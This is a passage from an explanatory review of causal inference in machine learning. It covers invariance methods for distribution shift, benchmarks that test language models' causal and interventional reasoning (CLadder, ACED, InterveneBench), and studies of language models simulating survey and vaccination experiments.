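Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal features, and s changes from 1 in training to −1 in the test. The model that uses only x does better once the sign reverses. However, the equation generates y from both x and r, so if we read it as a structural causal model, r is a cause too. The simulation shows that leaving out features whose relation to the outcome will reverse improves predictions after the reversal, whether or not those features are causes.

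*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) derives a condition under which testing a model in a new environment reveals whether it has learned causal features. Non-causal correlations must reverse in the new environment or become much noisier, so that models with higher accuracy in training environments are not reliably more accurate in the new one. Most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks probably don't meet this condition, since the same features gave the best accuracy in both the training and new environments. But if ordinary datasets rarely contain such reversals, people will rarely benefit from restricting their models to causes.

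Severe shifts do happen. Nastl and Hardt cite a hospital database whose information system changed in 2008. Models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate, while models that used clinical concepts defined by experts kept most of their accuracy.

### Choosing with a few new records

More data from the old environments can't always show which features to trust. According to *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), if the inputs include anti-causal or confounded features, ERM can stay biased however much data it gets, while IRM can approach the best predictor for new environments. But IRM can do this only if the training environments expose the unstable features. In the skin cancer example, suppose the training environments differ only in how common X₁ is. Kostin and colleagues show that IRM then gives the same model as ERM, with all four inputs. ICP selects only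 X₁, and the error of a model that uses X₁ alone can also be arbitrarily large in the new population.

A few labelled records from the new setting can help in choosing a model. Kostin and colleagues propose a method that fits a model to the old data for each plausible set of features, then uses the new records to discard the models that predict badly. If none predicts well enough, the method uses a model trained only on the new records.

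The number of new records needed to choose reliably between two models provably grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors in the new place. No algorithm can avoid this requirement. In the skin cancer example, the errors of the model with all four inputs and the model with the causes and X₄ differ by 0.06 when t is 1 and by 0.83 when t is 3. The smaller shift therefore requires about 15 times as many records, though a wrong choice there also adds much less error.

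Causal knowledge helps by reducing the number of candidate feature sets, and it helps most when the shift is large. Researchers don't always have this knowledge. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict one gene's activity from nine others, ICP's test rejected every set of features, which they attribute to hidden confounding, so they had to start with all 512 possible sets as candidates.

### Accuracy elsewhere and the effects of actions

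All these tests measure how well a model predicts in a new place when nobody has acted on its inputs, not whether it is right about the effect of an action. For example, Nastl and Hardt have one task that predicts diabetes and another that predicts high blood pressure, and in both they treat diabetes as a cause of high blood pressure. Each condition helps to predict the other, but treating one need not change the other.

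High blood pressure can be a stable sign of diabetes without causing it. Suppose that in every region 10% of adults have diabetes, and that 60% of those who do have high blood pressure, compared with 25% of other adults. Then 21% of people with high blood pressure have diabetes, compared with 6% of everyone else. Now suppose a drug brings everyone's blood pressure down to normal but has no effect on diabetes. A model that predicts diabetes from blood pressure will put everyone's risk at 6%, although 10% of adults will still have the disease.

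Even when a predictor's input is a cause of the outcome, the observed difference in outcomes may not match the effect of changing that input. Diabetes may raise blood pressure, but excess weight probably contributes to both. Curing someone's diabetes without changing their weight might reduce their chance of high blood pressure by much less than the 35-point difference in the records.

A real effect may also make no difference to accuracy, as in the kidney-stone records, because the best yes-or-no forecast can be the same for everyone. This may partly explain why the causal models in seven of the 16 tasks did little more than predict the more common outcome.

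Nastl and Hardt also describe a real case in which a model's accuracy across many hospitals would have been misleading. In the 1990s, researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were unlikely to die and could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would predict well at any hospital with the same policy. But if doctors used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept them alive.

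Records from a place where someone had changed the input itself would be a better test. For example, a clinic might choose patients by lottery and give them blood-pressure drugs. If diabetes then became less common among those patients, as the model would predict from their new readings, that would be evidence that lowering blood pressure prevents diabetes.

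## Do language models reason about interventions or recall what they have read?

Accuracy in a new hospital is only indirect evidence of causal knowledge. A more direct test is to ask a model what would happen if someone intervened, and compare its reply with a known answer. Researchers have done this mostly with language models, and the results are hard to interpret because a model can reach a right answer in more than one way. When asked whether altitude affects temperature, a model may simply repeat an answer from its training text, as in the "causal parrots" argument. Questions about an invented system whose parts have random names leave no answer to repeat, so the model has to work it out.

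### Familiar pairs and invented graphs

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT models the names of two variables and asked which caused the other. The pairs came from a public collection that researchers use to test methods for inferring causal direction from measurements. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models got up to 96% of the pairs right, while guessing would get 50%. Such knowledge is useful for drawing a causal graph, but the models could have read all of it.

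Kasetty and colleagues therefore used random letters as variable names. A typical prompt states that A causes both B and C, that there are no other causal relations, and that someone then sets B from outside. The model has to say whether A still affects B (it doesn't, because the intervention overrides A's influence) and whether A still affects C (it does). A model got credit for a relation only if it was right about it both before and after the intervention. GPT-4-turbo was right 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the graph and the variable, while Llama 2 was right 16% to 69% of the time. The GPT-4 models did about as well with random letters as with familiar names. By 2024, the best models could therefore apply the rule that an intervention removes the arrows into a variable, at least in graphs with two or three variables.

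Corr2Cause, one of two harder tests that Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of puzzles like those Roy and Parbhoo used. The model has to decide whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations and independences. Early models did little better than chance, as Xun (2026) notes in *Evidence-Type Competition*.

The other test, CLadder, uses a program to generate yes-or-no questions. The program picks a causal graph, some probabilities and one of ten question types, which span all three of Pearl's levels. It then calculates the right answer and puts the problem into words. Some versions use nonsense words or causal relations that contradict common sense, so that knowing the subject doesn't help. Jin and colleagues concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality".

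### What a high score on CLadder means

Recent models do very well on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's program to write 9,866 new questions and tested many models on them. The table shows accuracy overall and on two of the ten question types: the average effect of a treatment, and counterfactual questions about systems without randomness.

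| System | All questions | Average effect | Deterministic counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 74.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5, answering at once | 81.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 48.6% |

The last row is for a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It did better than GPT-5.5 did without reasoning, which is a problem for the test because the random forest never saw the causal graph. Clarke and colleagues trained it on other CLadder questions and gave it only superficial facts about each question, such as its length, its first two probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase".

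It could do this because the program leaves patterns in its questions. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to decide whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome, even when the question lists seven probabilities. The same shortcut would pick the wrong operation in the kidney-stone records. In another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording includes "not".

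Language models may have learned these patterns in training. CLadder has been public since 2023, and its questions have been copied to many places online. Generating new questions with the same program doesn't solve this problem, because a model that has learned the patterns can use them on questions it has never seen. Four open models that had probably not seen CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. After fine-tuning on 2,000 of its questions, all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%. The smallest model improved about as fast as one ten times its size, which suggests that they were learning something simple.

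Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Removing the background conditions and the description of the graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities made the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100% to about zero.

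They conclude that the models are most likely exploiting superficial patterns. Their results show that a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but not that the models can't reason. If a model does well without the graph, the question can be answered without it, but that doesn't show how the model answers when it has the graph. The random forest did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, so the patterns it found can't explain why GPT-5.5 scored 94% on them with reasoning. A model that had learned CLadder's shortcuts should also do best on the questions that depend on the word "not", where the shortcut is easiest, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 70% on those, compared with 93.5% overall. The models probably calculate some answers and take shortcuts to others.

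A second benchmark, CounterBench, has counterfactual questions that resemble CLadder's but use abstract names. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 49% and 52% on it, no better than guessing, even with reasoning. This could mean that their success on CLadder doesn't generalize, but CounterBench isn't a clean test either. A random forest scored 79% on it, so the correct answers must also be related to superficial features of the questions.

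Other benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) finds that few benchmarks cover interventions described in ordinary text, and that many causal tests use multiple-choice questions, which allow shortcuts.

### Drawing conclusions from data

CLadder provides the relevant probabilities, but an analyst usually starts with raw records. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 15 statistical traps, including Simpson's paradox, selection bias and applying a result to a different population. They generated 75 datasets with known causal structures and more than 500 records each. The easiest questions named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asked whether the treatment affected the outcome.

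Each model answered in two ways, by reading the data as text and replying directly, and by writing a program to analyse the data and then interpreting the output. The scores are the percentage of available marks.

| Model | Direct | With code | Confounding traps, direct | Confounding traps, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 43% | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 37% | 17% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 32% | 20% | 37% |
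| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 13% | 18% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% | 17% | 5% |

Writing code helped the stronger models, especially with confounding, but hurt some of the small ones, whose programs often failed. On the hardest questions, it raised o4-mini's score from 18% to 33%. Part of the difficulty with direct answers was therefore arithmetic, since few people could work out adjusted recovery rates by reading 500 rows. But even with code, o4-mini missed two thirds of the marks on those questions when it wasn't told what to adjust for.

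Prior beliefs could also override the data. Du and colleagues invented a drink and made two datasets, one in which it improved health and one in which it damaged health. They showed each dataset to three models twice, once calling the drink "HealthPlus" and once "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whichever dataset they saw. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases. In this example, what the models had learned from text about sugar and health made their analysis worse.

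All these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. A user can still run a good check on any model by replacing the names in a dataset with neutral ones and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

### Designing a study

Before analysing data, researchers have to decide which comparison would reveal the effect. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill using 744 published social science studies of real policies. The model receives a description of a policy, such as a tax cut, and its setting, but no causal graph. It then has to propose a method, the groups to compare, the variables to measure and the assumptions behind the design. A grader compares the proposal with what the original researchers did and scores it from 0 to 1.

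The best model on its own, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 on 74 studies published in 2025. On the 670 older studies it scored 0.746, which Shi and colleagues attribute mainly to memory of the papers. The detailed scores support this explanation:

| Part of the design | 2025 studies | Older studies |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Groups to compare | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Control variables | 0.65 | 0.94 |
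| Outcome variable | 0.66 | 0.92 |

GPT-5.1 was much better at naming the variables in older studies than in newer ones, but hardly better at choosing the method. The two sets of studies also differ in their mix of methods and policies, which could explain part of the gap.

GPT-5.1 chose the same method as the original researchers in only 49.3% of the 2025 studies. In 42 of the 74 studies, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that the policy affected with the change in a group it did not affect. Always choosing that method would have matched their choice 57% of the time, more often than any of the 12 models did without help. A system that divides the work among several copies of a model, including a critic, raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665 but its score for choice of method only to 0.515.

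More than one method can suit a policy, but the grader gives no credit for a sound alternative, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. InterveneBench also doesn't test whether a design would produce the right estimate. Even so, a model's first suggestion may not be the comparison an expert would choose.

### When records and experiments conflict

If a prompt contains hospital records and the results of a small trial, and the two support opposite conclusions, the model should rely on the trial. Xun studied this situation with small networks trained from scratch, so that no earlier training could affect the result.

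Each network has 25.7 million parameters and learned from invented worlds with 5 to 12 variables. In each of the 50 test worlds, raising X raises Y, but an unrecorded confounder makes X and Y negatively correlated in the records. This is a version of Simpson's paradox, with the confounder in the role of stone size. The prompt contains a few records from the world, and the network has to predict what Y would be if someone set X to each of five values. It has the direction right if its predictions rise with X.

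Xun trained separate networks on prompts with different kinds of evidence, and tested each on the kind it was used to:

| Evidence in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational records only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the bottom row may be noise, because with so few results even a perfect reader would get the sign wrong about 9% of the time.

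The top row is not really a failure of reasoning. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observational records alone don't determine the effect, and following the correlation was a good strategy in most of the worlds the networks trained on. The middle row is more worrying, because the prompt included interventions that showed the right direction. When Xun deleted the observational records from the prompts, the network was right in 7 of the 9 worlds it could be scored on, so it could use the interventions. Doubling the interventions while leaving the records in did not help.

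In a further test, the prompt always had four interventions, and the number of observational records varied. The network was right in 31 of 37 worlds with one record, 22 with two, and 17 with four. Replacing the numbers in the records with zeros restored much of its accuracy, so the drop in accuracy was due to the content of the records and not just the length of the prompt.

Xun raised the share of interventional examples in training from zero to 100% while keeping the evidence in the prompts observational. The predicted effects more than doubled in size but still had the wrong sign on average. The networks had learned from the interventional examples how large effects tend to be, but they took the direction from the observational records in the prompts.

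One weakness of the main experiment is that X had a positive effect in every training and test world, so a network could do well by always predicting an increase. On problems adapted from CLadder, where about half of the effects were negative, the networks did mostly predict increases. Xun then retrained them on worlds with effects in both directions. The network trained only on interventions still learned to predict the direction of the effect in worlds like those it had trained on, while the one trained on both kinds of evidence learned almost nothing about the effect.

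A larger network, with 0.93 billion parameters, also reversed the sign more often when it was given both kinds of evidence (14 of 44 worlds, against 3 of 50 with interventions only). But with interventions only, it was right in 14 worlds and predicted almost no effect in 33. These networks are tiny compared with commercial language models and take only numbers as input, so the experiment can't establish that GPT or Claude would make the same mistake. It does suggest that a user with both trial results and observational records could, as a precaution, ask the question again with only the trial results in the prompt.

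### ACED: finding a fault by experiment

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can choose their own experiments, whereas in the tests discussed so far someone else chose the evidence. In the main part, a production system's output has dropped, and the model has to find the cause and recommend a repair.

The benchmark describes a system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. Each description is based on a structural causal model that the language model can't see, with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls, called levers, act on the cause of the problem. Others only relieve the symptoms, do harm or have no effect. The names are realistic, but the benchmark assigns their causal roles at random, so the language model can't succeed by recalling what it has read about real systems.

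In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when the best rate is 25.6. This causes a nutrient problem that nobody can measure directly. The problem damages the leaves and lowers the yield, and dead leaf tissue is a reliable sign of it. Soil moisture and canopy temperature also correlate with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted, so an agent that adjusted them would not improve the yield.

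The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. In each turn it can do one of four things:

- measure up to 400 units, such as plants, as the system currently runs;
- set any combination of controls to chosen values on a fresh batch of 400 units;
- run Python code on the data it has collected;
- give its final answer, which ends the investigation.

It receives only the result of its last action and its notes from the previous turn, though its code can use all the stored data.

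Each world has one of nine causal structures, and an agent that trusts correlations fails in all of them. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which each of three leading models recommended a repair that worked.

| Structure | What makes it difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A variable that shares a hidden cause with the output looks like a cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
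| Selection | The observational records leave out some units | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the opposite sign to the effect | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate trap | One control changes the reported output but not the real one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | The best dose is in the middle of the range | 37 | 72 | 61 |
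| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Competing causes | Two separate faults each cause part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps some units and harms others, and there is a second fault | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The figures for Opus come from 540 worlds, and those for the GPT models from three runs on 54 of them.

### How ACED scores a repair

Chen and colleagues run the recommended repair on the hidden model. Writing U for the average true output, the score is

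(U with the repair − U with no change) / (U with the best repair − U with no change)

A repair counts as successful if it scores at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, the right irrigation rate raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week, so a successful repair would have to raise it to about 1,005. Raising the irrigation rate only part of the way might increase the yield a great deal and still fall short of that threshold.

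The agent must also explain the fault by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the misleading correlates, and stating whether each lever raises or lowers the output. The average mark for these items must be at least 0.8. If there is only one lever, naming the wrong signal is enough to fail. A world is accepted only if both the repair and the explanation pass.

GPT-6 Astra was accepted in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights were below 4%. The exact percentages are uncertain, since Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same worlds.

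The second part of ACED is much easier for most of these models. The agent is told what to find out, such as whether one variable affects another, and has to request suitable data and interpret it. Nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% of the simple questions correctly, and Astra's best score was 94%. On a harder set, which included choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group, Opus scored 94%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had repaired almost nothing, was also among the best with 90%. Both used a program that split the work into stages. Astra, the best model at repairs, did worse on this set, scoring from 41% to 77% depending on the program around it.

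### Where the investigations stopped

Chen and colleagues could check every experiment against the hidden model, including whether the settings an agent tried would have worked as a repair. The table shows the percentage of worlds in which a model reached each stage in its first run.

| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the fault |
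|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a lever and moved it the right way. They then usually failed because they had the wrong dose or missed a second control. Opus often failed earlier. In 41% of worlds it never tested a lever on its own, and in others it tried only the harmful direction, perhaps because the correlation in the records pointed that way.

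Agents that ran a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, so recognizing success was not the problem. But only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct explanation. That may not bother someone who just wants this greenhouse fixed, but the explanation matters more to someone who needs to know whether a different greenhouse is likely to have the same fault.

A simple script repaired 52.8% of the 540 worlds, while Opus repaired 36.5%. The script takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose. It uses correlations only to decide what to test first, and because it tries both directions, a correlation with the wrong sign does little harm. It also had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. However, it never solved a world with competing causes or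 a hidden subtype, and it could not explain the faults well.

Memory limited some of the models. When Chen and colleagues showed agents the full history of their investigation, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, though Sol's did not change. With 30 experiments instead of 15, Opus's rate rose from 17% to 30%. Part of the failure rate therefore comes from the rules of the test, and the same models might do better with good record-keeping and more experiments.

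ACED is the best evidence so far on whether language models can discover causes for themselves, because a model can't produce a working repair from recall alone and the scoring doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of its reasoning. Real investigations are easier in one respect, since an engineer's knowledge of greenhouses usually helps, whereas ACED makes it useless by design. But real systems also change over time and have faulty instruments, difficulties that ACED leaves out.

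### Recall, calculation and experiment

These tests measure three abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. The first is recalling a causal fact. A recalled fact can support a claim only as well as the studies behind it do, so recall can't support claims about a system that nobody has studied. Recall can also interfere with reasoning, as it did with the drink UltraSugar. Zhao and colleagues describe a related problem, in which GPT models tend to find causal relations in passages that don't contain any.

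Another ability is working out an answer from given assumptions, which current models often do well. The answer supports a conditional claim, such as "if stone size is the only confounder, open surgery is 5.4 points better", but doesn't show that the condition is true. A user can check the calculation or have the model write code that does it. A model may also suggest assumptions, which the user has to judge like anyone else's. The InterveneBench results are a reason to be careful with these suggestions, because the models often chose different study designs from the experts.

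An agent's ability to find causes by experiment can support a new causal claim about the system it worked on. The interventional data then justify the claim, and the agent's skill matters mainly because a poor investigator will miss the cause. A user can test the agent's recommendation by applying it to a fresh batch and comparing the result with an untreated batch. This would expose most of the failed repairs in ACED, but not those in the surrogate trap, where the reported output improves and the real output doesn't, so the user still has to know that the instrument measures what matters.

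## Do learned models predict the results of experiments?

The agents in ACED could run an experiment whenever they were unsure of a cause. But people often ask a model to predict the result of an action because they can't run the experiment, or because they want to know which of several experiments is worth running. Researchers have scored such predictions for trials in which people read a message or receive an offer, and for laboratory screens in which biologists switch genes on or off in cells.

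### Simulated survey respondents

The best-known test on people is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. For example, a random half of the participants might read an argument for a policy before everyone says how much they support it. The researchers described an imaginary American to GPT-4, added the text that one group had read, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary people in every group and used the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted effect.

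The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human forecasters. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on almost the same experiments, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read, so recall of the results can't explain the success. GPT-4 may have drawn on reports of similar older experiments, but that is a legitimate way to forecast a new one.

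Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, each of which tests many interventions at once, though pooled expert forecasts did about as well as GPT-4's there. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, according to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology. He adds that combining the model's forecasts with human ones predicted the results better than either alone.

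### How a high correlation can hide wrong sizes

A correlation measures whether larger forecasts go with larger effects, and it doesn't change if every forecast doubles. Suppose five messages raise support for a policy by between 1 and 5 percentage points, and two forecasters predict these effects:

| Message | Real effect | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
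| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Correlation with real effect | | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Average error | | 3.0 | 0.8 |

Forecaster A's forecasts correlate perfectly with the results, but their average error is no smaller than if A had forecast no effect for every message. A is more useful than B to a campaign that only wants the best message, because A correctly picks message 5 and B picks message 4. But if a message must raise support by at least 4 points to be worth sending, A wrongly approves messages 2 and 3.

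A user who knew that A always predicts twice the actual effect could halve its forecasts. The user would have to estimate that correction from experiments with known results, and it would work on a new question only if A overestimates by about the same factor there.

### Getting the direction right

Some tests don't measure whether a model can predict the size of an effect. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in economics. For each one, the model had to choose between the real conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Many of the papers were old enough to have been in the model's training data.

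The researchers asked the model each question several times. It was almost always right on 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong on 18%, so getting the same answer repeatedly is poor evidence that the answer is right. Experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were particularly difficult.

Predicting who responds most is also harder than predicting the average effect. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

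Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used GPT-4o to simulate people discussing foreign-policy decisions in small groups. The simulations reproduced the direction of the human result in five of six comparisons, though sometimes not its size. The human experiments were published in 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may include descriptions of them. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people, which depends less on getting the size right.

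### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Researchers who simulate people usually check whether the simulated answers look like real ones, because this doesn't require an experiment. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether passing this check shows that a model can predict an intervention's effect. They used an experiment that gave 59,508 people in 62 countries either one of 11 short interventions on climate change or no intervention. Participants then rated their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and could do a tedious task to have trees planted.

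Li and Ji gave three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) the profile of each real participant and the text of any intervention that person had received. They compared the models' answers with the predictions of two ordinary regressions fitted to real data. All outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on a person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
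| Average error on a treatment effect | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors on the effects were twice as large. The regressions were fitted to real answers, which nobody has before running an experiment, so they can't forecast a new one. Still, the comparison shows that two methods can predict individual answers about equally well and differ greatly in how well they predict effects.

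Li and Ji then chose prompts by how realistic the models' answers were for people who had received no intervention. The most realistic answers came from prompts that included the real answers of six similar people. But these prompts increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt told the models to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions. It reduced this error in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher looking only at realism would not have reliably picked it.

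Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose people vary enough that even a perfect forecast has a root-mean-square error of 25 points on individual answers, and an intervention raises the average answer by 3 points. A model that leaves out the intervention but is otherwise perfect will have an error of √(25² + 3²), or about 25.2 points, on treated people's answers. Missing the whole effect adds only about 0.2 points to the error, which would be hard to notice in a check for realism.

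The models also overestimated how closely actions follow beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and doing the tree-planting task was 0.11 among real participants, but in GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. When Li and Ji rewrote interventions to argue the opposite, the simulated effects on beliefs and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but the effects on action followed no consistent pattern. The models seem to have predicted people's actions largely from their stated views.

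Realism was also an unreliable guide in two other experiments, with 20,785 participants. All three experiments concern climate change, and Li and Ji acknowledge that larger or newer models might behave differently.

### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of individual trials, a use closer to what a health agency might need. It used two finished trials that tried to increase COVID-19 vaccination and checked the outcome in official records. The Swedish trial offered some people 200 kronor (about $20) and tested several other treatments. The trial in rural Ghana assigned whole villages to a health message or to a low or high cash payment.

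The researchers set aside a fifth of each trial as a pilot and tested forecasts on another three fifths. They used GPT-4o as released. They used four open models as released and after fine-tuning on other vaccination experiments and surveys, on the pilot, or on both. The table gives each model's forecast of the Swedish payment's effect, in percentage points. The payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points in the test sample.

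| Model | As released | Tuned on related studies | Tuned on the pilot | Tuned on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 45.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.4 | −5.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | | | |

After tuning on related studies, the four models predicted effects of about 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the same payment, so even the direction of the predicted effect depended on the model. But this was a weak test of how much models can learn from earlier trials, because the training data contained only two cash incentives with recorded behaviour. One had raised vaccination by 1 point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it by 14.

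GPT-4o's seemingly impressive forecast of 4.2 may reflect recall, because OpenAI trained the model after the Swedish results came out. But exposure doesn't guarantee recall, since neither OLMo 2 model reproduced the Swedish trial's results even though the trial is in their training data.

Tuning on the pilot made the forecasts much less erratic by bringing them close to the pilot's results, including its chance errors. The raw effect of the payment in the pilot was only 1.6 points, and the models tuned on the pilot alone forecast 1.6 to 2.8. Over all five Swedish treatments, these models had typical (root-mean-square) errors of 2.3 to 3.0 points. Forecasting no effect for every treatment gave an error of 2.3, and using the pilot's own estimates, with no language model, gave an error of 1.7.

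In Ghana, the high payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but it raised vaccination by 11.2 points in the test villages. The models had mostly memorized each pilot village's vaccination rate by the village's name, which was of little use in other villages. As a result, their estimates of the payments' effects shrank towards zero. This improved some forecasts, but only because the pilot results were so far from those in the test villages.

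These trials are too small to prove that the tuned models had learned nothing about the treatments. Chance variation in the test sample could by itself produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 points in Ghana. For the same reason, a model's agreement with one trial of this size is weak evidence that it can forecast effects.

The Swedish models did learn something about who gets vaccinated, mainly from four questions about attitudes to vaccines. Prediction-powered inference corrects forecasts with a randomized sample. Using the models' predictions in this method improved precision as much as recruiting up to 15% more participants with known outcomes would have. A regression on the same four questions did almost as well.

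### Confounding inside a simulation

A simulated experiment can be confounded even though the researcher writes every prompt. George Gui and Olivier Toubia argue this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), using product price as their example. A researcher might ask a model whether a shopper would buy a drink at $3, then change only the price in the prompt to $6. In a real trial, nothing else would differ. But in the model's training text, high prices go with other facts, such as an airport shop or expensive competitors. Changing the price can therefore also change which unstated circumstances the model's answer reflects.

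Suppose the model knows exactly how often people buy the drink in two places:

| Price | Ordinary shop | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 60% | 90% |
| $6 | 30% | 70% |

The researcher has an ordinary shop in mind but doesn't mention it. At $3 the model treats the chance of an airport as 10%, and at $6 as 80%. Its forecasts are

At $3: 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 63%

At $6: 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 62%

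Doubling the price appears to lower sales by 1 point, when it would actually lower them by 30. The simulation estimated P(buy | price), but the researcher wanted P(buy | do(price)). This is the same mistake as in the kidney-stone totals, with place of sale as the confounder instead of stone size, and it occurs even though every figure in the model is correct.

Assigning prices to the simulated shoppers at random wouldn't help. Random assignment works in a real trial because it can't affect facts that were already settled, such as where the shopper is standing. In the simulation, the model fills in the place of sale after it is given the price, so the price can affect the place.

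Stating the place in the prompt would fix this example, but no prompt can include every detail, and a simulated shopper may give unnatural weight to the details that are included. Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment, including that the researcher varies the price and keeps everything else the same. Psychologists usually hide such information from human participants so that it won't influence their behaviour, but human participants, unlike the model, already know which shop they are in.

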